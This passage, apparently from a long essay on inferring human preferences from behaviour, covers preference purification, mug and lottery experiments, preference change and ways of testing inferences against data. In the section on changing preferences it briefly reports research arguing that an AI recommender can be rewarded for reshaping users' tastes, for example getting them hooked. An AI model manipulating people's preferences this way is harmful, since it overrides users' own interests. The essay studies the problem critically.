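In a separate test, nine people rated 174 statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Some of the statements were inferred motives, and others came from a competing system whose output is mostly facts and habits.

| Participants' average rating | Inferred motives | Rival system |
|---|---|---|
| Depth ("reveals something important about who I am") | 1.17 | −0.37 |
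| Accuracy | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in depth was statistically significant. The motives were no more accurate than the rival's statements and may have been less accurate, but that difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.08). One person in the later study said a therapist would need several meetings to reach the same conclusion. Another learned that cooking with friends was in tension with his research and wondered whether his life was in disarray. He agreed that there was a tension but not that it was bad for him.

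These ratings show that people recognise themselves in the motives, but not that the motives caused the behaviour, because people also recognise themselves in false explanations of their choices. Requiring repeated evidence doesn't solve this problem. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps an inferred preference only if many separate events support it, which guards against chance events but not against misreading all of those events in the same way. It also infers hidden motivations for 200 synthetic users, built by pooling real people's histories, so no actual user can say whether those motivations are right.

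A better check would be whether behaviour changes when the supposed reason for it changes. Zhao and colleagues' system inferred that one participant browses social media to cope with difficult work, and browses more when she is uncertain about the work. If so, she should browse less on days when someone has told her exactly what to do. If she browses just as much, the reason the system inferred is plausible but is not why she browses.

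## Whether there is a true preference to recover

Methods that correct for human error assume that the person has a true preference to recover. An analyst using the present-bias model, for example, removes the effect of impatience and treats what remains as the person's real preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification, and many economists use it to judge whether a policy makes people better off. But the calculation will produce a preference even if the person never had a settled one.

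### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a layer of faulty psychology, which gives the agent poor information and fails to carry out its decisions. Psychologists have studied the faults in detail, but nobody has explained how the inner agent forms its preferences. The axioms of rational choice don't explain this, since they only describe which preferences are consistent with each other.

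Infante and colleagues' main example is a man called Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. The manager wants to arrange the food to suit Joe's real preference. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* popularised such arrangements, judge welfare by what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. So Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these and the same feelings as Joe.

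SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to weigh one against the other, and no known theory guarantees that he can work out how by reasoning. If he can't, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. He could also decide to always take the fruit, which would make his choices consistent. But he would have invented that preference, and the manager couldn't use it to learn what Joe wants.

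Some economists might identify the rational agent with the slow, deliberate system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues come close to this in their model of social media, where they treat system 2's preferences as the user's own. Infante and colleagues doubt that system 2 is such an agent. Automatic processes evolved first, and deliberate reasoning may mainly help them with difficult cases, so there is no obvious reason to expect deliberate reasoning alone to produce a complete set of preferences. This puts the burden of proof on those who assume that it can, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

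The objection also has limits, which Infante and colleagues accept. Energy suppliers often sell exactly the same product at different prices, and customers faced with complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely call this a mistake because the tariffs, unlike cake and fruit, have an objective ranking by price, and almost everyone would rather pay less.

### A mug with two prices

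In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and each of a range of sums of money. The experimenters gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups faced the same outcomes, leaving with either the mug or the money, but the median value they put on the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers.

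The usual explanation is that losing something feels worse than gaining it feels good. An analyst could add this to the forward model by assuming that people weigh a loss about 2.3 times as heavily as a gain. Dividing the selling price by 2.3 then gives $3.12, and the two groups agree. But this assumes that the students who were choosing valued the mug correctly. Another analyst might think they overlooked how much they would enjoy owning it, and multiply their answers by 2.3 instead. Both corrections fit the data perfectly, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes this difficulty in general.

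The large effect of a small change in the question suggests that the question helped to create the students' answers. The experiment doesn't prove that they made up their valuations on the spot, because they could have had a stable value of about $5, which one question pushed up and the other pushed down. But nothing in their answers reveals such a value.

Asking people in advance, when temptation is weaker, doesn't always reveal a true preference. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Present bias can't explain the difference, because every snack was a week away. If an automated pantry took a considered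 weekly order from its owner, the order would therefore depend on the time of day.

### Ranking only what the choices agree on

One response is to stop looking for a preference behind the choices and define welfare directly by what people choose. In the approach Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel, the analyst counts *x* as better than *y* only if a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y*. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines this as never choosing *y* when *x* is available.

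This ranking can't be circular. Suppose someone unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A. If offered all three, they could not pick B, because A is available, or C, because B is available, or A, because C is available. But they have to pick something, so the three choices can't all be unambiguous.

The cost is that many options stay unranked. Take a student who would value the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling.

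| Alternative to the mug | When choosing | When selling | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | Mug is better |
| $5 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | None |
| $10 | Takes the money | Sells the mug | Money is better |

This standard doesn't rank the student's mug against $5, so a policy that replaced one with the other would leave the student neither better off, worse off, nor equally well off by this standard.

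Infante and colleagues explain that Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the gap by removing "suspect" choices, which are those made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. If the student had misheard the selling prices as cents, we could discard the answers about selling, and $5 would rank above the mug. But no such impairment is obvious in the original experiment. An analyst could call the dislike of losses an impairment, but would first have to justify calling it a mistake.

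### Replies to the objection

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan can accept much of this criticism. They concede that nobody can measure true preferences, and they define a preference as what someone would choose with more deliberation, which doesn't require a perfect reasoner inside the person. Researchers can give people more time and fewer distractions and see what they choose. But the definition is incomplete, because a student could deliberate carefully about both versions of the mug question and still answer them differently. A usable definition has to specify the question and the circumstances as well as the amount of thought.

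Defenders of purified preferences can also allow them to depend on context. Someone may prefer wine at dinner and tea at breakfast without being mistaken at either meal. An analyst would then have to find out which parts of the context matter to the person, rather than assume that none do. Another option is to require less of the person choosing. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes actual, informed and ideal preferences, and defends the informed kind against the inner-agent objection. Joe could be well informed about cake without being SuperReasoner. This standard is easier to apply, but an informed Joe might still be influenced by the display.

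Infante and colleagues offer a compromise they call regularisation. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed fitting a model that includes biases in how people weigh probabilities and losses, then setting those biases to zero and using the corrected model to choose. Infante and colleagues accept this use of the model if the doctor needs a consistent basis for the decision, but they reject the claim that the patient had these preferences all along. They compare this use of the model to the work of an economist who maps unemployment and has to give every job seeker one home address, although some have two and others have none.

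### Letting people correct themselves

Researchers can ask people which of their own choices were mistakes, rather than deciding for them. The statistician Leonard Savage asked himself this in the 1950s, after the economist Maurice Allais presented him with two pairs of gambles. This table shows what each gamble pays, depending on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

| Ticket | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
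|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Within each pair, both gambles give the same prize for tickets 12 to 100, and for the other tickets the two pairs are identical. The independence principle in Savage's own theory therefore implies that someone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. Savage switched to gamble 3 and wrote that he had corrected an error.

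The principle did not determine which choice Savage should change, since switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2 would have been just as consistent. He decided by asking himself whether he would exchange a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000, and found that he would not. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that he had only consulted another of his preferences.

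In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied this kind of reflection in an experiment with 110 participants, mostly students. They first explained six principles, including independence, and asked participants whether they wanted a choice made for them according to each one or would rather choose for themselves. Participants chose to follow the principle about 85 per cent of the time. They chose to follow reversed versions, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A, only about 10 per cent of the time. This suggests that they weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them.

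Participants then chose between lotteries. One principle was that removing an option someone didn't pick should not change their choice. A participant could violate it by picking a 20 per cent chance of $10 from a set of three lotteries, then picking a 40 per cent chance of $6 after the third lottery was removed. People who had endorsed a principle violated it about as often as people who had not.

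Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants where their lottery choices conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, and let them change the choices, the principle, both or neither. Participants changed their choices to fit the principle in 47 per cent of the 468 conflicts, gave up the principle in 13 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations of such principles are mistakes by people's own standards.

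Later work supports a narrower conclusion. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data for each of the six principles separately. They found that participants were reliably more willing to change their lotteries to fit the real principle than its reverse in only two cases, transitivity and the principle about removing options. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of 500 people, participants changed their lotteries to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its reverse in 31 per cent. Some of these revisions may therefore show only that participants were willing to follow any rule on the screen.

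Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the principle about removing options. The difference appeared again but was smaller. On average, participants corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the real principle by changing their lotteries, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed one. About half the participants had endorsed the reversed principle, so many may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

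Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd reversed rules had made the real ones look better. They left out the reversed rules, let participants reconsider all their choices, and used lotteries that might give people a reason to break a principle. For example, one lottery offers a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9. The other offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9. Both depend on the same random number, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the first will pay nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who hates regret might therefore knowingly choose the second, despite its worse odds.

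About 70 per cent of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that participants kept their choices and eventually rejected the principle. The researchers could classify about half the participants, and 52 per cent of those intentionally violated at least one principle. Intentional violations were significantly more common than mistakes for three of the four principles tested. The exception was the rule against choosing worse odds, which the example above illustrates.

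### How much authority reflection has

These experiments show that people disown some of their choices once they see what those choices imply. An analyst who corrects such a choice is following the person's own judgement. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball use this idea in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020) to measure attitudes to risk. They show people their inconsistent answers to hypothetical questions and let them reconsider.

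However, a revised choice may be no closer to a preference that existed beforehand. The participant with the three lotteries could restore consistency by picking the $10 lottery both times or the $6 lottery both times, and the principle doesn't favour either. Participants may also have started to want consistency only because someone had explained a principle to them. Nielsen and Rehbeck say they don't know where the mistakes come from and acknowledge that people may value consistency for its own sake. They treat the revised choices as more authoritative because participants had more information when revising. This is a reasonable normative assumption, but the experiment doesn't test it.

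It is also unclear whether more reflective people favour the principles. In the online study, people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their lotteries to fit independence as to give up the principle (36 against 17 per cent of conflicts). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If more reflection led everyone to the same answer, we might expect the higher scorers to agree more with one another.

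### Preferences that change

A person may have a clear preference today and a different one next year. Suppose a listener values an hour of folk music at 6 and an hour of jazz at 4. A year of folk would leave these values unchanged, while a year of jazz would raise jazz to 9 and lower folk to 3. Folk is better by the listener's present values, but after a year of either genre the listener would be glad to have heard that one. A music service that wants the highest ratings at the end of the year will play jazz, because 9 is more than 6. The same reasoning could justify getting someone hooked on slot machines, since they would then place a high value on playing them.

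Micah Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers who assume fixed preferences can unintentionally reward an AI system for this kind of influence. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides people's preferences when it pushes them into situations where they choose very badly by their own reward function. This definition would cover an app that offers bets late at night, when its users have least self-control, but it would not clearly cover one that makes people love betting, since they might then be choosing well by their new reward function.

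A service could ask for the listener's consent before changing their tastes, or accept only changes that come from better information. Both are also normative assumptions. Requiring consent means judging each change by the listener's present values, which would have ruled out many tastes that people are later glad they acquired.

Measuring a preference can change it too. Giving students a mug to find out their selling price may make them value it more. A service that keeps measuring preferences and making recommendations gets its new evidence from people it has already influenced. If a music service's listeners play more jazz in December than they did in January, the service could compare them with a random group whose recommendations had not changed. This would show how much of the increase the service had caused, but not whether it had helped people discover a taste they already had or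 given them a new one.

### Following the norms of a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. In their view, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, and a utility function leaves out much of what those values, norms and reasons mean. They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should agree on those standards.

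A human housekeeper doesn't need a theory of how much the owner truly wants crisps. The job comes with expectations, such as keeping to the shopping list and asking before doubling an order, and an automated pantry could meet them too. Roles also protect people other than the one being served. An accountant should refuse to hide a client's income, even if the client's wish to hide it is stable and carefully considered.

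Most of these roles, however, include finding out what someone wants. A housekeeper who never bought milk because the owner forgot to write it down would be bad at the job. Somebody also has to work out what a role requires, and observers can mistake a habit or a shared taste for a norm. People may disagree about the standards, or agree on bad ones. So norms can't replace inference about preferences, but they can guide it. For example, people might agree that stocking a pantry should depend more on Sunday's shopping list than on Friday night's eating. That is a normative assumption they couldn't have got from the eating records.

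### Which uses need a stable preference

Some uses of inversion don't require an inner preference. A search engine that corrects for position estimates what people would click on if they looked at every result. A hospital may want to know what a tired radiologist would have concluded about the same X-ray after a night's sleep. Both are questions about behaviour under conditions that someone could describe and, at least sometimes, create. Forecasting how drivers will respond to a new car tax does require stable values, because the estimates must still hold after the tax changes, but the drivers don't have to endorse those values on reflection.

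Designers of feeds and automated pantries need a target they can state and defend. It could be the user's answer to a particular question at a particular time, as in the surveys that ask people which posts they want to see. The designers have to explain why that answer should count for more than a click, and check whether it changes with the question's wording or the time of day. If it does, they can report a range, as Bernheim and Rangel's method does for the mug, or let the user decide which answer to follow.

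Whether a person has a stable preference matters most when someone overrides that person's current request by claiming to know what they really want. It also matters when a system learns a reward function from one set of choices and relies on it for years in unfamiliar situations, because this assumes that the same values still apply. An automated pantry can order fewer crisps because its owner asked for that on Sunday. If the owner asks for more on Friday, the pantry can point out the conflict, but it would need much better evidence to refuse on the grounds that the owner doesn't really want them.

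## How an inference about preferences can be tested

An automated pantry should not refuse its owner's request without evidence that it has inferred the owner's wishes correctly. Accurate predictions of what the owner eats are not enough, because someone who loves crisps and someone who merely can't resist them may eat the same amount. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they have to test such inferences by comparing them with something they can observe or control.

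### How much predictable behaviour a theory captures

Accuracy is hard to interpret even for someone who only wants predictions, because the available data never explain all of people's behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a theory's error with the lowest error that any rule could achieve from the same information. They call the result completeness:

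$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{error of the theory}}{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

One of their tests used 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. For each of 50 lotteries, the students named the sum of money they considered equally good. The naive rule predicts that people value a lottery at its average payout. Under expected utility theory, people may also dislike risk, and under prospect theory they may also misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The researchers estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts each student's answer to be the average of other students' answers for the same lottery.

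| Prediction rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes 36.43 of the 38.23 points of error that a rule based on the lottery alone could remove. Most of the remaining error arises because students valued the same lottery differently, which no such rule can predict. But completeness doesn't show that a model describes people's preferences, since the lookup table is 100 per cent complete by definition and contains no description of preferences.

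Completeness also depends on the data. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a theory of how people play unfamiliar games was 68 per cent complete for one set of games and 97 per cent for another. A high completeness score may also mean only that a theory is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Researchers can check for this with the measure of restrictiveness in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020). They fit the theory to randomly generated behaviour and divide the theory's average error by that of a simple baseline, so a theory that can fit anything scores 0. Liang (2025) reports in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that prospect theory scores only 0.28 on two-outcome lotteries. Its good fit to the Zurich answers is therefore weak evidence that it describes how the students were thinking.

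A stricter test is to predict the new data without fitting the theory to them. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, used parameter values from earlier research to predict the Zurich students' answers about gains. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it has when fitted, and expected utility kept 85 per cent. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to results worse than they expected, kept only 3 per cent, so its apparent success had come almost entirely from fitting.

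These measures help researchers choose between theories of behaviour, but none of them compares an inferred preference with a known one.

### Simulated people with known rewards

Researchers can program simulated people with a reward function, record their choices and check whether a method recovers the function from those choices, much as Banerjee and colleagues did for the attention biases of simulated drivers. Such tests catch programming errors and show how much data a method needs and which quantities the data can't identify.

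However, the simulated people choose in whatever way the researcher assumes. If simulated snack eaters have no present bias, a method that ignores present bias will infer their preferences correctly. But for the present-biased snack eater described earlier, the same method would wrongly infer that a harmful snack does more good than harm.

One team could make the test harder by programming the simulated people and keeping its assumptions secret from the team that infers their rewards. This would show which errors a method can handle, but only among those the first team thought to program.

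### Paying people to have a goal

Experimenters can also give real people a known goal. In the induced-value method, which the economist Vernon Smith set out in 1976, they promise to exchange otherwise worthless tokens for cash. If a red token pays $3 and a blue one $1, participants who want only the money should value one red token as much as three blue ones. A method for inferring preferences should recover this three-to-one ratio from their choices, even if participants sometimes make mistakes.

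Fudenberg and colleagues also gave people a known goal. They asked online workers to make up sequences of eight coin flips, and said they would pay only if a computer program could not confidently identify the sequences as human-made. The workers therefore had a reason to be as random as possible. Models that assume people switch too often between heads and tails predicted the 21,975 sequences better than guessing did. Someone who didn't know about the payment might have concluded that the workers liked variety. Even the best of these models achieved only 24 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing, so researchers who knew the goal still did not fully understand the errors.

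Testing an explanation on options whose value is known can also show that it is wrong, even when it fits people's choices well. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) describes an experiment in which Ryan Oprea asked people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. If a lottery has a 10 per cent chance of paying $25, its mirror pays $2.50 for certain. Participants' valuations of the mirrors followed the pattern that prospect theory predicts for lotteries, even though the mirrors carried no risk.

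Suppose someone values that mirror at $5, although it involves no chance. Prospect theory can fit this answer by assuming that money is worth its face value to them and that they treat a 10 per cent chance as if it were 20 per cent. Oprea argues that the pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what the options are worth. If so, some of what economists have measured as attitudes to risk may be mistakes in answering complicated questions. But participants may have misunderstood the mirrors and treated them as lotteries, so the experiment doesn't show that attitudes to risk play no part.

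The weakness of induced values is that the preference is artificial. Participants may care about finishing quickly or pleasing the experimenter as well as about the payment. Tokens also don't tempt people the way food can, so a method that ignores temptation could recover every token's value and still infer the wrong preferences from what people eat at night.

### Agreement with human observers

People infer one another's preferences all the time, so another test is whether a method's conclusions match theirs. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 students a set of 47 cards, each showing several options and which one an imaginary person had chosen. For 43 students, the options were bags of sweets, and they ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. The others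 saw combinations of electric shocks and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

The researchers' model adds up the utilities of everything in an option, assumes noisy-rational choice and applies Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, each sweet is worth 1 or 2, and the observer starts with a 40 per cent probability that X is worth 2.

| What the person chose | Probability that X is worth 2 |
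|---|---|
| X instead of A | 51% |
| X instead of A or B | 56% |
| A bag with X and A instead of one with X and B | 40% |

The last choice leaves the probability unchanged because the person would have got X either way.

For sweets, the Bayesian model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking. Jern and colleagues also tested a rule that ranks choices only by how surprising they are, which reached 0.74. This rule fails when someone picks one of four bags that all contain X, because the choice is unlikely to happen by chance but is no evidence that they like X. Another model combined ten simple features, such as how many sweets the person turned down. Its correlation averaged 0.77 on cards it had not been fitted to, while the Bayesian model scored 0.98 on the same cards without any fitting.

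The model did less well for shocks, where two versions of it had correlations of 0.90 and 0.93. The students also agreed less with each other. In an earlier report of these data, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, the researchers formed four groups from 29 of the students who had ranked shocks. Simple features explained the rankings of two of these groups, nine students in all, better than the Bayesian model did.

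In a second experiment, with 160 people, two rules of thumb conflicted. Lee takes a bag containing sweets X and A, and turns down two other bags of two sweets each. Rachel takes X alone, and turns down two other single sweets. Lee gave up more sweets, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but Lee may have chosen the bag for A. On average, participants thought that Rachel liked X more, as the model predicted. A theory from 1974 included both rules but gave no way to decide which should count for more.

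These results are good evidence about how observers reason. But the people on the cards were imaginary, so neither the students' inferences nor the model's could be checked against real preferences. Evans and colleagues' comparison with human judges had the same limitation. If observers share a mistake, such as overlooking temptation, a model that also makes it scores higher.

Models that predict different behaviour can also pass the same test. Jern and colleagues replaced the logit formula with a linear rule, in which each option's probability is proportional to its utility, and the correlation for sweets was still 0.96. Suppose someone chooses a bag containing sweet X over a bag containing sweet A 75 per cent of the time. Under the linear rule, X could be worth 3 and A worth 1. If we add a sweet worth 2 to both bags, the linear rule predicts that the person will choose the bag with X 62.5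 per cent of the time, while the logit formula still predicts 75 per cent. The shocks were more informative, because the linear rule's correlation for them fell to 0.71.

### Predicting the effect of a new policy

If a model has captured what people value, it should predict how they will respond to circumstances they have never faced. In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The payments came to about a quarter of an average family's income. To evaluate the programme, its organisers randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and used another 186 for comparison.

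Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model only to families who had not yet received any subsidy. In the model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each older child will go to school, work for pay or stay at home. They then predicted what families in the subsidy programme would do, and compared the predictions with what those families did.

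They could do this without data on subsidies because children's wages varied. Suppose parents earn 100 pesos a week, their child could earn 40, and a subsidy pays 15 for going to school. The family has 115 pesos if the child goes to school and 140 if the child works. Without a subsidy, a family whose parents earn 115 and whose child could earn 25 faces the same choice. The second family's decision therefore helps to predict how the first will respond to the subsidy.

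This reasoning assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like any other peso. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, did not have to assume this, because the data they used to fit their own model included families who had received the subsidy. But those families could then no longer be used to test the model independently.

Todd and Wolpin's model predicted that 74.9 per cent of girls aged 12 to 15 in the programme would attend school, and 74.4 per cent did. For boys, the figures were 77.1 and 76.3 per cent. These close matches slightly overstate the model's accuracy. It had predicted attendance a few points too low for children of this age without the subsidy, so it must have overestimated how much the subsidy raised attendance.

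The predicted effects were also more accurate for girls than for boys. The experimental estimates of the increase for girls ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 percentage points, and one of the model's predictions was 10.1. For boys, the model predicted an effect of similar size, but the experimental estimates were smaller and usually not statistically significant. The model was least accurate for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school. It overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, though there were too few of these children to measure the subsidy's effect precisely.

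Todd and Wolpin also simulated other subsidies. They predicted that paying nothing for the early grades, and 43 per cent more for grade six and above, would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter at the same cost. The experiment didn't test this forecast, though it gives some reason to trust it. Liang cites related evidence from Gechter and colleagues, who found that models of people's decisions were a better guide to such payments in new places than black-box methods were.

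A model can predict how parents respond to a subsidy and still be wrong about what they want. Suppose parents value the future benefits of a year of schooling at 100, and their child could earn 70 now. With a present-bias factor of 0.6, those benefits count for only 60, so they send the child to work. A subsidy of 15 raises the value of schooling to 75, so they send the child to school. A model in which parents have no present bias and value the benefits at 60 makes the same predictions. But parents who send their child to work without a subsidy are making a mistake under the first model and not under the second.

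Asking parents to decide a year in advance would distinguish the models. Parents with present bias would then discount the wages too, compare 60 for school with 42 for work, and choose school. Parents who valued schooling at 60 would compare it with wages of 70 and choose work. But no new policy could distinguish a model from its reversed version, described earlier, in which people want the opposite and choose what they want least.

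### Acting on the inference

The most direct test of whether an inference is useful is to act on it and see how people fare, but this seems to be rare. The Google Maps study, for example, compared recommended routes with the routes people drove, but didn't measure whether drivers were later glad of their route. The studies of feeds built from people's stated wishes come closer to this test because participants compared the results, but what someone likes straight away may differ from what they are glad of a month later.

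A pantry company could run a better test by randomly assigning some customers to receive orders based on their inferred preferences, while the others keep the usual system. A month later, it could ask both groups what they regretted buying and measure how much food they had thrown away. If the first group had fewer regrets and wasted less food, the company would know that the new orders had helped, whichever theory of their preferences was correct.

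However, orders can help even if the software has inferred nothing about each person's preferences. For example, halving everyone's crisps might reduce regret on average. To rule this out, the company could send some customers orders based on the inferred preferences of a similar customer. If these orders worked just as well, the software would have inferred what customers of that type prefer, but not what each person prefers.

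The software could also order the right things for the wrong reason. Suppose it infers that an owner wants fewer crisps for their health, when the owner is really trying to save money. Ordering fewer crisps satisfies the owner either way. The mistake would show only if the shop offered free crisps and the software didn't order them. And if an order changes what people like, high satisfaction afterwards doesn't show that it matched what they wanted before.

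### A proposal for a combined benchmark

These tests miss different errors, so researchers could learn more by running them all on the same people. The following design is a proposal. It would track the customers of a grocery app, and the teams developing rival methods would submit their predictions before each new stage.

| Stage | What participants would do | What kind of wrong model it could expose |
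|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Shop for tokens with known cash values, sometimes in a hurry | One that mistakes the effects of haste or screen position for preferences |
| Groceries | Order real food, sometimes for today and sometimes for next week | One that ignores present bias |
| Questions | Say the next day what they had wanted, while a housemate guesses | One that agrees with observers but not with the person |
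| New rule | Face a new price, or a requirement to order a day ahead | One that has only learned past habits |
| Baskets | Receive a basket based on their own inferred preferences, on another customer's, or on predicted purchases | One that knows the typical customer but not the individual |

Simulations would come before all of this, to check that each method could recover known preferences from the planned amount of data.

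The records would have to include what participants bought, what they saw and turned down, the price and screen position of each item, the time of each order and the date of delivery. The organisers would have to randomise positions and delivery dates to separate their effects from differences in taste. They would also need participants' consent to link purchases to answers and to change baskets.

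The last stage would need the most people. Suppose 30 per cent of customers regret something in a basket based on predicted purchases, and a good inference would reduce this to 25 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the organisers would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 3,750 for the three kinds of basket. They would need more to allow for dropouts, or to test whether a method worked less well for some kinds of customer.

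The organisers should publish a separate score for each stage. A single total would require them to weigh correct forecasts against regretted purchases, and a company planning prices would weigh these differently from one filling people's cupboards. The organisers also need to state in advance which of a participant's answers counts as the target, and that choice is a normative assumption. Without it, if someone wants two bags of crisps when asked after lunch and four when asked before dinner, the organisers would have no grounds for marking an inference of three as wrong.
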